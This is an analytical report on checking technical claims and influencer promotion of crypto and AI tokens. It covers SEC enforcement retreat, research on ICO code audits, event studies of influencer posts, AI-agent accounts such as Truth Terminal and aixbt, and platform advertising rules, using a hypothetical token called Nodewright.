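The SEC has dropped many of the crypto cases it brought under President Biden, including those against the exchanges Coinbase and Binance. On 31 March 2026 it dismissed several cases over wash trading, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm lists the case against the company Gotbit among them, but the SEC (2026) filed a proposed settlement with Gotbit that July and dropped its claims against one individual, Fedor Kedrov.

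The SEC has given limited reasons for dropping these cases. When it ended the Coinbase case in February 2025, it said that doing so would help it reform its approach to crypto and that it was not judging the merits. It called its decision to drop the charge against Soulja Boy "an exercise of its discretion". SEC chair Paul Atkins and others who support the change argue that the agency had been making policy through lawsuits when it should have been writing rules. The Coinbase case fits their argument, since the SEC had accused the company of failing to register, not of lying to customers. The SEC has since explained its view of the law in the March 2026 interpretation and has proposed new exemptions.

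That argument is less convincing for touting and wash trading. The duty to disclose payment for promoting a security is decades old, and Mayweather's case had made it widely known that the duty applies to tokens. Faking trades between accounts with the same owner is deceptive however one classifies the token. New registration rules wouldn't have made either practice acceptable.

John Reed Stark, who once led the SEC's internet enforcement office, argues that Atkins is tearing down the firewall regulators had built between crypto and the wider economy. Other critics suspect political favour in the Tron settlement. White, in *Activity tagged "Justin Sun"*, estimates that Sun put between $112 million and $233 million into crypto firms linked to President Trump. The timing alone doesn't prove that this money affected the SEC's decision. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Ends Case Against Crypto Billionaire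 Justin Sun* (2026) describes the settlement as part of a much broader effort to resolve Biden-era cases.

The SEC still pursues people who steal, as in the cases against Fuller, Basile and the AI investment clubs. The cases it has abandoned relied mainly on rules about registration, hidden payments and manipulation. Abandoning them is unfortunate for the regulation of technical hype, because a regulator can enforce those rules without having to check technical claims, such as whether a network really trains models on 4,000 computers.

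States and private lawyers can take over some of this work, as the Texas order and the AI16Z lawsuit recently showed. Securities lawyers discussed the subject at a 2026 conference, on a panel titled "Filling the Void". But state orders often don't include refunds, and lawyers who bring class actions usually earn a share of what they recover. They had a reason to sue AI16Z, which had once been worth $2.5 billion and still had a treasury, but would have little reason to spend months looking for an anonymous promoter who made $33,300 from Nodewright.

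## Technical claims checked against code and practice

Researchers have examined technical claims about tokens more directly than regulators have, starting with claims from the 2017 boom. Hundreds of projects that year held initial coin offerings (ICOs), selling new tokens to the public, usually before they had a working product. Supporters argued that buyers wouldn't need to trust the issuer because smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, would carry out the issuer's promises automatically.

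### Promises and code in 2017

In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) studied the 50 ICOs that raised the most money in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total. They collected the promises in each issuer's white paper, sale agreement and marketing, then read the code to see whether it enforced them. They could audit 45 of the projects. Filecoin had released no code, and the other four used proxy contracts or bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, which takes even an expert a long time to interpret.

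| Promise | Projects that made it | Projects whose code didn't enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the supply of tokens | 40 | 11 |
| Destroy ("burn") some tokens | 19 | 7 |
| Release insiders' tokens gradually ("vesting") | 36 | 25 |

The vesting result matters most for a token like Nodewright, whose issuer gains by selling early. Twelve projects had code that let someone change how the token worked after the sale, and eight of them had not disclosed this.

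Some projects put only part of what they promised into code. The messaging company Kik said it would receive its 30% of Kin tokens in ten quarterly instalments, and the code did that. A separate white paper set out a daily release schedule for another 60%, which belonged to a foundation, but Cohney and colleagues found no code for it.

Paragon shows that checking the code for promised features isn't enough. Its code contained the supply limit and burning function that the issuer had described, but it also charged a fee on every transfer. Cohney and colleagues modelled the fee and found that it would eventually use up all the tokens. An outside auditor had already certified that the code had no major flaws, while advising the issuer to make the fee clear.

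Missing code doesn't prove that an issuer broke a promise, because the issuer could carry out vesting by hand or through an ordinary contract. The researchers also acknowledged that they might have overlooked some code. They studied only the largest sales, and the promises they audited concerned control of the tokens, not the performance of a product. They did find that by January 2019, 11 of the 50 projects had not released even an early version or a demo of their product.

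Buyers seem to have valued issuers' promises but paid little attention to whether the code enforced them. Tokens whose issuers promised vesting had higher returns than those whose issuers didn't, but returns did not visibly differ between promises the code enforced and those it didn't. This is a correlation in a small sample. Of the five most popular ICO rating websites, only one published anything about code quality.

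### Exaggeration and fundraising

In *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard* (2019; final version in the *Journal of Business Venturing*, 2021), Momtaz used language-analysis software to look for exaggeration in the white papers of 495 token offerings. Issuers systematically exaggerated, and those who did raised significantly more money in less time. Their tokens had lower initial returns once trading began, and their projects were more likely to fail.

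Momtaz argues that each buyer in an ICO has too little at stake to investigate the issuer's claims. When trading starts, people who know more can sell, and everyone else can see the price fall. But the issuer has already collected the money, so the correction comes too late for the people who bought in the sale. Nodewright's pool has no separate fundraising stage, since trading begins as soon as the pool opens, so its issuer would have to sell before doubts spread.

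Software that scores wording can detect overstatement, but it can't check facts such as the number of computers in a network, so it could miss a modestly worded lie. In *Trust, but verify*, Phua, Sang and colleagues looked at facts instead, using dated snapshots of 5,935 ICOs to find issuers that had misrepresented their offerings across listing websites. The misrepresented ICOs were more likely to be scams, and less sophisticated investors were more likely to buy into them.

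CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Disclosure and Information Intermediaries Strengthen the Credibility of Initial Coin Offerings* (2022) reports that projects that disclosed little or nothing were significantly less likely to raise money if analysts or rating platforms had rated them. Good ratings were also associated with better later returns and fewer long-term failures. But a rater that doesn't read code can more easily penalise a project for disclosing too little than for making false technical claims.

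### AI computing off the blockchain

Code on a blockchain can enforce a promise about supply or vesting, but AI tokens come with promises about computing, most of which happens off the blockchain. Of ten well-known AI-token projects in 2025, only Cortex ran its AI models mainly on its own blockchain. SingularityNET's AI services run on outside servers, while the blockchain handles listings and payments. Ocean Protocol stores data elsewhere and uses its blockchain to control access. Fetch.ai's agents also run off the blockchain and use it mainly to settle payments and confirm identities.

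This is sensible engineering, and it isn't deceptive if the issuer explains it. For buyers, though, the blockchain's guarantees then cover only the tokens. It can record that Nodewright paid a volunteer, but not whether the volunteer's computer did any training. Some projects use financial incentives to compensate for this. Numerai, which collects financial predictions, requires data scientists to stake tokens on their models and penalises them for poor results. Bittensor pays people whose models score well, though the scorers could collude.

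The location of the computing also affects whether a decentralised AI network can be switched off. After the US government switched off Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, traders began to bid up tokens tied to decentralised AI on the argument that no company or government could switch off such a network, according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*. That may be true of a ledger with thousands of copies, but a model on one rented server stops when the hosting company shuts the server down.

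An issuer can offer evidence that outside computers did the work they were paid for. *Toward Web 4.0* distinguishes three kinds:

- A cryptographic proof shows mathematically that a program produced a given result. Current proof systems can't verify a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.
- A fraud proof depends on challengers. The network accepts a result unless somebody shows, within a set period, that it is wrong.
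- With hardware attestation, a secure part of a chip signs a statement about which program it ran. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Without any of these, buyers have only the issuer's word. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because Nodewright's server might run something different from the code on its website. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes the related point that securing an AI system requires knowing and controlling the environment it runs in.

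A project can fall short of its technical claims even if nobody lied. For *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters* (2023), Winecoff and Lenhard interviewed 21 blockchain project builders and eight investors in 2022. Many believed in decentralisation but admitted that it was hard to deliver, partly because they had to develop products quickly and their funding created conflicts of interest. An audit that finds a central server where the white paper promised a decentralised network therefore provides little evidence of intent, on which US securities fraud cases often depend.

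### What public records show about AI tokens

The survey by Shen and colleagues is the broadest attempt to examine AI tokens from the outside. It began with 1,837 listings in seven AI-related categories on CoinGecko, a website that tracks token prices.

| Reason for removal | Listings removed | Listings left |
|---|---|---|
| No market value on 1 September 2026 | 545 | 1,292 |
| Duplicates or claims on other listed tokens | 15 | 1,277 |
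| Listed only as an AI meme coin | 216 | 1,061 |
| No description from any source | 82 | 979 |

Almost half the listings were gone before the researchers examined whether the projects used AI. Of the 979 remaining descriptions, 87 mentioned neither AI nor agents. Those 87 are not necessarily cases of AI washing, since a token can end up in a category without its issuer claiming anything. The result also doesn't show that the other projects use AI, because a description only had to mention AI or agents to pass this test.

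Of 750 usable descriptions, 44 mentioned both agents and the governance of a project in the same sentence, but on closer reading only ten described agents that took part in governing. In 23 of the others, the token gave its human holders a vote, and in 11 the project set rules for agents. One of the ten described AI16Z's agent-led investment fund. Buyers who sued over that token alleged that people had been operating the agent by hand, which the description alone could not confirm or rule out.

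Blockchain records allow a stricter test, because they show what people did with a product. Shen and colleagues examined one service on the Base blockchain that lets AI agents pay for things online. It had handled 432,913 payments, but they totaled only $130,171, and the median payment was about a tenth of a cent. About 80% of the money moved on a single day in December 2025, when one sum of $9,997 was repeatedly split in half as it passed between accounts. At least 42% of that day's total was the same money counted more than once. The figures cover one service on one blockchain, so agents may be paying more elsewhere.

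The researchers found similar inflation in a public registry where anyone can list an AI agent and leave feedback. The registry held 505,567 feedback entries from only 21,872 addresses, and on one blockchain a single address had written all the feedback. Hundreds of good reviews for a Nodewright agent in such a registry might all come from one reviewer.

Public evidence can therefore establish whether a token trades, whether its published code is active, and how much money passes through a service. The researchers matched no public code to 615 of the 979 tokens, although their search may have missed some. Outsiders can't establish what runs on a private server, how well it performs, or who controls an address. They can refute a claim that contradicts the public record, but a claim they can't refute may simply fall outside that record.

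### White papers written by machines

Readers of ICO white papers treated language errors as a warning sign, and language models make few. *Hitting the Right Note* concludes that lexical complexity, roughly the richness of a white paper's vocabulary, can improve disclosure and influence investors. But a rich technical vocabulary doesn't guarantee any content. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reproduces a conversation on X in which AI agents discuss "fractal neural networks". One agent calls them "perfect for identifying self-similar patterns in market data", and another says they could improve decentralised finance, but none of the quoted posts gives a test result.

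*Crypto Whitepaper Syntactic Sovereignty* (Startari, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim about machine-written white papers. Startari collected 10,000 white papers for tokens launched between January 2022 and March 2025 and ran them through a parser, a program that maps the grammatical structure of each sentence. The parser looked for nested conditions ("if… and if… then"), clusters of words such as "may" and "must", and chains of confident assertions. A program Startari calls the Deceptive Syntax Anomaly Detector combined these features into a risk score.

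The score had a Spearman correlation of more than 0.4 with unusual inflows of money followed by collapse. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no consistent relationship. At 0.4, one ranking accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other (0.4 × 0.4), though the result would still be interesting if it holds up.

The grammatical pattern is not evidence that a machine wrote the papers. Startari's *When Grammar Sells You a Lie* describes all 10,000 as AI-generated, but the collection begins eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. To show that the pattern identifies machine authorship, a researcher would have to test it on papers whose authors are known, including many by people, because lawyers have written nested conditions full of "may" and "must" for centuries. The refusals that the fox8 botnet posted by accident are much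 better evidence of machine authorship.

The score is no better at identifying deception. Most AI tokens lose most of their value whether or not anybody lied. Among those that Shen and colleagues followed from April 2025 in a case study, the median surviving token had kept only 21.8% of its value by September 2026. A token launched during a boom might also attract a sudden inflow of money and then collapse, regardless of the grammar in its white paper.

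The false claim "Nodewright trains its models across 4,000 computers" contains no conditions and no "may" or "must", while the honest claim "If enough volunteers join, and if tests succeed, the network may be able to train small models" contains several of the features that raise the score. Startari also treats abrupt changes in the predictability of a paper's grammar as a sign of manipulation, but the grammar of an honest white paper might change just as abruptly between the product description and the legal warnings. A promoter who learned which features raised the score could tell a language model to avoid them.

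*Do Whitepaper Claims Predict Market Behavior?* (Farzulla, 2025) measured how closely the purposes stated in white papers matched the way markets treated the tokens. The pilot covered eight cryptocurrencies and found an overall match of 0.719, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.623 to 0.953. Even a precise estimate would not show whether the technology worked, since traders can believe a false white paper.

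It may not matter much to a buyer whether a person or a model wrote a white paper. One that a model drafted from accurate test results is more useful than one that a person made up, and checking the claims is the way to tell them apart.

### Checking Nodewright's claims

Suppose Nodewright's issuer publishes this advertisement: "Our 4,000 volunteer computers train AI for 90% less. Supply is fixed at 310 million tokens, and the team's share is locked for a year. We will be the world's leading AI training network." It contains five claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

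| Claim | Best available check | What the check leaves open | What a regulator could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply is fixed | Public code | Whether the issuer will replace the token with a new one | Readable code and a list of everyone who can change it |
| The team's tokens are locked | Public code and blockchain records | Whether insiders hold more tokens at other addresses | A signed list of all insiders' addresses |
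| 4,000 volunteer computers | Payment records, then an outside inspection | Who owns the computers | Operating records and an independent sample |
| 90% less | Outside test | Whether the result holds for other models | A test report, filed before the claim appears |
| The leading network in future | None | Everything | The assumptions behind the forecast |

To check the code, a reviewer first confirms that the source code Nodewright published matches the program on the blockchain. The reviewer next finds every function that can create tokens, charge fees, unlock a balance or replace part of the program, and identifies who can use it. Then the reviewer simulates many transactions, which is how the flaw in Paragon's fee was found.

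Checking code has become much cheaper. Shen and colleagues describe a tool based on a language model that scans 1,000 lines of smart-contract code for security flaws in about 14 seconds, for about one cent. Checking whether code does what its promoters claim is a somewhat different task, but a regulator or an exchange could plausibly automate a first pass over every token it deals with.

Blockchain records can show whether the team's 200 million tokens are in a locked contract. They could also show that Nodewright pays 4,000 addresses every day, but not that those addresses belong to 4,000 different people, because one person can create that many in minutes. Payment records can therefore refute a claim about the number of people paid more easily than they can confirm it. If only 30 addresses have ever received a payment, the issuer would need to explain the discrepancy.

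To confirm the number, an inspector could pick 100 of the supposed computers at random and send each a small training task without warning. If only one computer in the network were real, it would have to do all 100 tasks, and the delays would probably reveal this. Hardware attestation would be stronger, since each chip signs with its own key. Neither method proves that the computers belong to volunteers, because the issuer could have rented them all. The inspector would also need contracts and payment details, which only a regulator, or an auditor given access by the issuer, is likely to see.

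The 90% figure depends on what the issuer compares itself with. Suppose training a certain model costs $10,000 without compression, $1,250 with the best public method and $1,000 with Nodewright's. The saving is 90% compared with no compression but only 20% compared with the best public method. Both numbers are correct, but a customer choosing between suppliers needs the 20% figure. The test must also hold model quality constant, since it is easy to cut costs by training a worse model.

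The issuer wouldn't have to publish its method, because an independent laboratory could run it in confidence and report the costs, the comparison and the quality of the model. Consumer law in the United States and Europe already lets authorities challenge a claim like this if the issuer has no evidence for it, but neither MiCA nor the SEC's proposed rules require an issuer to file test results before it advertises. Such a requirement would make the issuer pay for the test, and only the issuer knows how the method works. It would also burden small honest projects heavily, so a regulator might limit it to numerical claims.

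No evidence available today can show that Nodewright will lead the world in AI training. A regulator can ask what the forecast assumes or prohibit it, as MiCA prohibits claims about a token's future value in a white paper.

The token could be worthless even if all four checkable claims are true, because its holders have no share in Nodewright's revenue. A regulator could require issuers to state, next to every performance claim, what holders receive when a customer pays, which in Nodewright's case is nothing. Issuers can disclose this without commissioning a test or revealing a trade secret.

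## Prices and losses after influencer promotion

An audit can show that a technical claim is false, but not whether anyone lost money because of it. Researchers have looked for losses by studying token prices after influencers' posts and by asking investors. Prices tend to fall in the weeks after a crypto influencer mentions a token, and people who follow influencers' advice report more losses to fraud than other investors do. It is much harder to show that the promotion caused these losses.

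### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a price moved around an event, such as a post, beyond what it probably would have done anyway. The researcher chooses a time window and estimates a comparison return, which is the return expected without the post. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the comparison return, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window.

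The comparison often comes from a market model. The expected return is *a* + *b* × *M*, where *M* is the market's return that day, and the researcher estimates *a* and *b* from earlier prices. Suppose Nodewright trades on an exchange and usually moves 1.5 times as much as other AI tokens (*a* = 0, *b* = 1.5). An influencer praises it on Monday:

| Day | Nodewright's return | Other AI tokens | Expected return | Abnormal return |
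|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +10% | +4% | +6% | +4% |
| Tuesday | −5% | −2% | −3% | −2% |
| Wednesday | −8% | −2% | −3% | −5% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −3%. Someone who looked only at Monday's price would attribute the whole 10% gain to the influencer, but six percentage points of it came from a general rise in AI tokens.

The length of the window also matters. *The echo chamber effect resounds on financial markets* (2022) studies influencers' posts about GameStop and other meme stocks, using a market model and a window of ten days on either side of each post. *The Credibility Cryptocurrency Valuation* (2021) studies Elon Musk's tweets about Dogecoin and uses ten hours, because the effect may disappear quickly. Other news is less likely to affect the results in a short window, but a slow decline won't show up in it.

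Small new tokens are difficult to study in this way. A token that launched last week has no price history from which to estimate *b*. Daily prices can also hide a rise if the price collapses the same day. If the rise and collapse in Nodewright's pool had happened within a day, daily prices would show only an 85% fall.

### Returns after crypto influencers' posts

The main study of crypto influencers is by Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Crypto-influencers*. They examined about 36,000 tweets from 2021 and 2022, in which 180 of the most prominent influencers mentioned more than 1,600 tokens. The Kelley School of Business, where three of the authors work, and ProMarket's *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023), an article by the fourth, report these averages:

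| Period after the tweet | Average return |
|---|---|
| First day | +1.83% |
| First two days | +1.57% |
| Day 2 to day 5 | −1.02% |
| Ending on day 10 | −2.24% |
| Ending on day 30 | −6.53% |
| Ending on day 90 | −18.90% |

The results were worse for small tokens, which ChainCatcher describes as those outside the top 100 by market value. By the researchers' rough estimate, a person who bought a small token on the day of the tweet and held it for 30 days would have lost 7.9%. About 58% of the influencers described themselves as financial professionals or experts, and their followers did worse than other influencers' followers. The losses were even larger when the self-described expert had a big audience.

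ProMarket's article describes the long-run figures as buy-and-hold returns and doesn't mention subtracting a market return. Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in 2022, so a token that no influencer had mentioned could easily have fallen 18.9% in 90 days. The gap between experts and other influencers is more informative because both groups were tweeting in the same market, though they may have picked different tokens.

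The researchers consider the rise and fall in prices consistent with pump-and-dump schemes, but also with more innocent explanations. Some influencers may sincerely believe that prices only go up, and others may mention whatever is already popular to gain followers.

Other research finds a similarly brief price effect. *YouTube 'crypto influencers' shown to have short-term impact on small-cap trading* (2023) describes a study of more than 1,000 videos from channels with over 200,000 subscribers. The videos affected the prices of lower-value tokens, and only in the very short term. Maître, Pugachyov and Weigert, in *Twitter-Based Attention and the Cross-Section of Cryptocurrency Returns*, counted posts from all users about each token from 2018 to 2022. When a token received more posts than its 30-day average, its return tended to be higher that day and the next.

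That result is a little worrying, because a language model can write any number of posts. But important news also makes people post and buy at the same time, so the finding doesn't establish that a thousand automated posts about Nodewright would have the same effect as posts by a thousand people who each chose to write about it.

A more recent study suggests why prices might fall after a recommendation even if the recommendation had no effect. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* describes the study, which Dominik Papies presented in 2026. Papies and Jan Jacobsen used a language model to extract recommendations from about 46,000 videos published on 231 YouTube channels between 2016 and 2022. They then simulated buying each asset the day after the video and holding it for a year.

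The median portfolio did 43 percentage points worse than the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The recommended assets had typically beaten the market over the week, three months and year before the video appeared. So the influencers were often recommending assets that had already risen, and some of those would have fallen back even without the promotion.

Channels that focused on crypto had higher returns than the others, mainly because of a few very successful picks, but their portfolios also had severe peak-to-trough losses. These returns don't necessarily contradict Merkley and colleagues, because the YouTube data include the crypto booms of 2017 and 2020, when almost any token was likely to rise. The S&P 500 is also a poor comparison for a token, so beating it in a boom year is weak evidence of an influencer's judgement.

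Papies and Jacobsen found that subscriber numbers, views and verified status would not help viewers choose a reliable channel in advance.

### Why poor advisers keep their followers

Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, tested whether people abandon influencers who lose them money, using 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for discussing shares. They took each share's abnormal return over the 20 trading days after a post and reversed its sign if the post was negative, so a correct warning counted as good advice. Because a few lucky calls can make anyone look skilled, they also used a statistical model to separate skill from luck.

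They estimated that 28% of the finfluencers were skilled, and that following them would have earned abnormal returns of up to 2.6% a month. The advice of another 17% neither helped nor hurt returns. The remaining 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that following their advice produced negative abnormal returns, which averaged −2.3% a month. Most of this group did only mild damage, but a smaller set, about 9% of all the finfluencers, averaged −9.15% a month.

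The skilled finfluencers had fewer followers than the others, posted less, and tended to go against recent price movements and news. The antiskilled and the unskilled were persistently too optimistic, and the antiskilled also chased shares that had already risen. Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that followers may mistake frequent posting for expertise, or may prefer people who invest the way they do.

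The percentages probably don't carry over to tokens. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, says the data run from July 2013 to January 2017, and all the posts were about shares. Shares give investors a claim on a company's profits, and investors who think a share is overpriced can often bet against it, which is rarely possible with a token like Nodewright. A finfluencer's followers seldom buy enough of a large company's shares to move the price. When a token trades in a small pool, their purchases push the price up, so bad advice looks right on the first day.

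The followers' behaviour seems more likely to carry over, since it depends little on what they are buying. If people treat constant posting as a sign of expertise, promoters can use language models to fake that sign with almost no effort.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, was the first of two automated X accounts that became famous for promoting tokens. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the chatbot's posts about a meme inspired an anonymous user to create the token Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a token. Truth Terminal soon endorsed GOAT. In little more than a week, the token had a market value of over $500 million.

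Truth Terminal wrote about the meme and praised the GOAT token, but a person created the token, and other people hyped and bought it. Somebody also gave Truth Terminal a wallet containing GOAT, and its promotion raised the value of those tokens to more than $1 million, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025). A human influencer with free tokens would have had the same conflict of interest.

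*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) puts Truth Terminal's assets under management at only $17,485 on 30 November 2025. Withdrawals could explain part of the difference, but AI-agent tokens in general also lost between 88% and 99% of their combined value from January to mid-2025.

The meme coin GOAT is good evidence that a chatbot's endorsement can attract many buyers, but weak evidence about technical hype, because its buyers weren't relying on a claim about computing power or training costs. The chatbot itself was, however, part of the attraction.

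### What happened after aixbt's posts

The second account, aixbt, comes closer to technical promotion because it presents itself as an analyst. According to ChainCatcher, it posts about a token, project or topic about ten minutes past each hour and answers more than 2,000 mentions a day. ChainCatcher's writer was almost certain that no person wrote the replies, but was judging from outside the project.

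The project has its own token, AIXBT, which launched through Virtuals Protocol, a service for creating AI agents and selling tokens tied to them. Yu and colleagues counted 421,080 token holders, while the agent itself managed only $3,393. They classed the agent as an adviser rather than a trader. They couldn't verify whether software or a person had initiated its transactions, because a blockchain records a wallet's transactions but not who decided to make them.

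Three sources give figures for prices after aixbt's posts:

- BeInCrypto reported that aixbt had promoted 416 tokens, of which 48% rose, with an average return of 19%.
- CryptoRank described a trader's one-week test of 117 tokens that aixbt had picked. The average gain was 24.18%, in what was a fairly bad week for the market.
- ChainCatcher summarised another one-week report, which found real price jumps, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million. Most went back to normal trading within hours.

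None of these figures comes from a proper event study. The 19% average is not compared with any benchmark return, and AI tokens were rising fast in late 2024. The average also depends heavily on the winners. Even if the other 52% of tokens had stayed flat, the 48% that rose would have needed to gain about 40% on average. A follower who bought one or two of aixbt's picks had a good chance of missing those gains. If most jumps faded within hours, the profit went to the fastest traders, which are often other bots.

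By mid-2026, aixbt's own token was worth about 1.2 cents, 98.7% below its peak of $0.9426, according to CoinGecko.

### Who lost money on agent tokens

Some buyers bought early and sold at a profit, so a falling price doesn't show how much buyers lost. Yu and colleagues came closer to measuring losses by examining 925,323 holders of tokens tied to 11 AI agents on the Solana blockchain. Their study doesn't cover aixbt, which runs on the Base blockchain.

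The tokens' holders had at one point been ahead by a total of $2.4 billion. The tokens later fell an average of 93% from their highest prices. The holders had by then lost a total of $191.7 million, while the agents' own treasuries still had more than $30 million in paper gains.

The top 1% of wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. If those wallets had no losses, the other 99% lost about $2 billion, or roughly $2,200 per wallet. One person can own many wallets, so the loss per person may have been larger.

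The treasuries' gains didn't protect token holders, because the price of an agent's token had little connection with what the agent owned. Some tokens were worth, in total, more than 10,000 times the assets their agents managed. Developers of ElizaOS, the software behind the AI16Z agent, told Yu and colleagues in interviews that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialised data.

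These are some of the best figures on buyers' losses, partly because they come from transaction records rather than buyers' memories. But they cover all holders, including any who never saw a promotional post.

### The survey of finfluencers' followers

The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees US brokers, published *Finfluencer Followers and Social Media Scrollers* (Ko, Green and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported that, among investors who believed a fraudster had targeted them, 69% of finfluencers' followers had lost money, compared with 26% of other investors. FINRA's own announcement also limited the figures to this group. The finding does not prove that finfluencers cause their followers to lose money.

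The survey covered 2,861 US investors and ran online between July and December 2024. Respondents reported how often they made "investment decisions based on recommendations from a social media personality" (FINRA Foundation, *2024 National Financial Capability Study Investor Survey Instrument*, 2025). Those who answered "frequently" or "sometimes", 26% of the sample, counted as followers.

Only people who said they believed they "were targeted in an investment fraud or scam" during the past year were then asked, "Did you lose any money as a result of the fraud or scam?" The 69% therefore excludes ordinary investment losses, such as money lost when Nodewright fell after someone bought it on an influencer's advice, unless that person regarded the sale as a fraud.

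| | Followers | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a fraudster had targeted them | 16% | 3% |
| Lost money, among those targeted | 69% | 26% |
| Lost money to fraud, among everyone (calculated) | About 11% | About 0.8% |

The last row is the better comparison, and it still shows a very large gap, but the sample is small. The percentages imply that about 120 followers and 60 other investors said someone had targeted them.

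The survey also provides little evidence about tokens. Respondents said whether they had invested in cryptocurrencies, but Ko and colleagues don't report fraud losses separately for those who had. To take part, people needed investments in stocks, bonds, funds or other securities outside a retirement account, so the survey probably missed many people who owned only tokens.

Investors who followed finfluencers were younger than other investors and had smaller portfolios. They answered fewer questions correctly on a test of investment knowledge (41% against 47%), yet more of them rated their own knowledge highly (66% against 52%). The difference in fraud losses remained after the researchers controlled for age, knowledge and other characteristics, but something they didn't control for could still explain it. For example, people who enjoy taking risks may both follow finfluencers and fall for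 scams that no finfluencer mentioned. The survey also didn't ask who had promoted the fraud.

Followers also reported doing more research. They used an average of 7.5 other sources of information, compared with 4.2 for everyone else, and 41% had checked a financial professional's background with a regulator, compared with 13%. Some may have started checking only after a fraud, but the figures still give little support to the idea that telling people to do their own research will protect them.

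### What would show that promotion caused the losses

Price studies and the survey have opposite gaps. Merkley and colleagues knew what the influencers posted and what the price did, but not who bought. Ko and colleagues knew who lost money, but not which posts they had seen or what they had bought. A researcher who wanted to know whether an influencer's posts cost Nodewright's buyers money would need to connect three kinds of record:

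1. each wallet's purchases and sales, with times and prices, which the blockchain provides
2. which users saw the post and when, which the platform knows
3. a link between those users and their wallets, which usually requires their consent or an exchange's records.

Comparing people who saw a crypto influencer's posts with people who didn't wouldn't show that the posts caused losses, because the people who saw them were already more likely to buy tokens. A randomized experiment would give the most convincing evidence. A platform could delay promotional posts by a day for a randomly chosen half of its users, then compare what the two halves bought and how much they lost.

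Researchers could, without a platform's help, study paid posts whose dates were fixed by contract weeks earlier. An influencer who is free to choose the day may wait until the price is already rising, but a contract rules that out. Enforcement cases sometimes reveal these contracts and the wallets that received the payment, which would also show whether the promoter sold while followers were buying. The hourly posts by aixbt are similarly useful because their timing doesn't depend on the market, although its choice of token may.

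None of these methods would isolate the effect of a technical claim. Buyers might respond to the figure of 4,000 computers, to the influencer's fame or to a rising price. Separating these effects would require the same influencer to promote the same token to similar audiences, with the figure in only some posts.

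## Platform rules, disclosure rates and payment for posts

Social media companies can stop a promotion within hours, without proving that it is false or waiting for a court. They have the most control over advertisements, because an advertiser has to submit the text and pay before anyone sees it. Influencers and AI personas mostly use ordinary posts, which go up immediately and are usually reviewed only if a filter flags them or somebody complains.

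### Screening advertisements

Google's *Cryptocurrencies and related products* bans advertisements for token sales, liquidity pools, trading signals and crypto investment advice worldwide. Exchanges and software wallets can advertise in approved countries if they have the local licence and Google's certification. In the European Union, for example, they need authorisation under MiCA. The policy also covers YouTube advertisements, which advertisers buy through Google.

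X's *Financial products and services* also bans advertisements for initial coin offerings. To advertise, exchanges and wallets need certification from X and any licence the target country requires. Under Meta's *Cryptocurrency products and services*, anyone who advertises a trading platform, crypto lending or an invitation to invest in crypto needs written permission and a recognised licence or registration. TikTok's *Financial Services* sets similar conditions for exchanges that advertise in Australia.

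Google would have to reject an advertisement for Nodewright's token sale even if all its claims were true, so its reviewers wouldn't need to verify the number of computers. But Meta and X both accept educational content about blockchain technology without requiring a licence. The issuer could buy an advertisement there headed "How 4,000 volunteers are training AI", leave out the token and rely on curious readers to find it. A reviewer would probably mistake the advertisement for an article about technology.

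Screening also misses clear violations, such as the 1,267 illegal financial advertisements that the FCA found on Meta's platforms.

### Labels on paid posts and AI content

For ordinary posts, platforms rely mainly on creators to declare payments and AI content. In March 2026, X became the last major platform to offer a label for paid posts, according to EMARKETER's *X adds paid partnership labels for creators*. Instagram has had one since 2017. Rijo's *Explaining AI influencer* (2026) describes the settings for AI content on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) describes X's optional AI label.

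| Platform | Paid posts by creators | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "Paid partnership" tag | Setting for AI-generated profiles |
| TikTok | Branded content setting, with limits that vary by country | Label for realistic posts |
| YouTube | Box to tick for paid promotion | "Altered content" setting |
| X | "Paid partnership" label | Optional "Made with AI" label |

In 2021, YouTube showed its paid-promotion notice for only the first 20 seconds of a video, according to Mozilla (2021). Instagram automatically flagged posts that looked like undisclosed advertising, rather than relying only on users to disclose it.

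X banned paid crypto posts in June 2024, then allowed them again in March 2026 if they carried the new label, according to Roy's *X reopens platform to sponsored crypto posts after policy update* (2026). X had mistakenly left crypto on its list of prohibited industries, so early reports said the ban was still in force.

The ban remains in Britain, the European Union and Australia. Payment Expert's *X bans crypto and financial influencer partnerships in UK and EU* (2026) notes that firms there can still buy formal advertisements where X permits them. So even if an authorised firm approved the Nodewright influencer's post, a creator in London couldn't publish it on X as a paid partnership. Publishing it without that label would also break the rules, but the post would look the same as unpaid praise.

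TikTok had taken a similar step in 2021, when it banned creators from promoting cryptocurrency for pay, as Forkast reported in *TikTok bans crypto promotions amid concerns over targeting of young users*. Under TikTok's *Branded Content Policy* (2025), content prohibited in a creator's paid post may still be acceptable as an advertisement.

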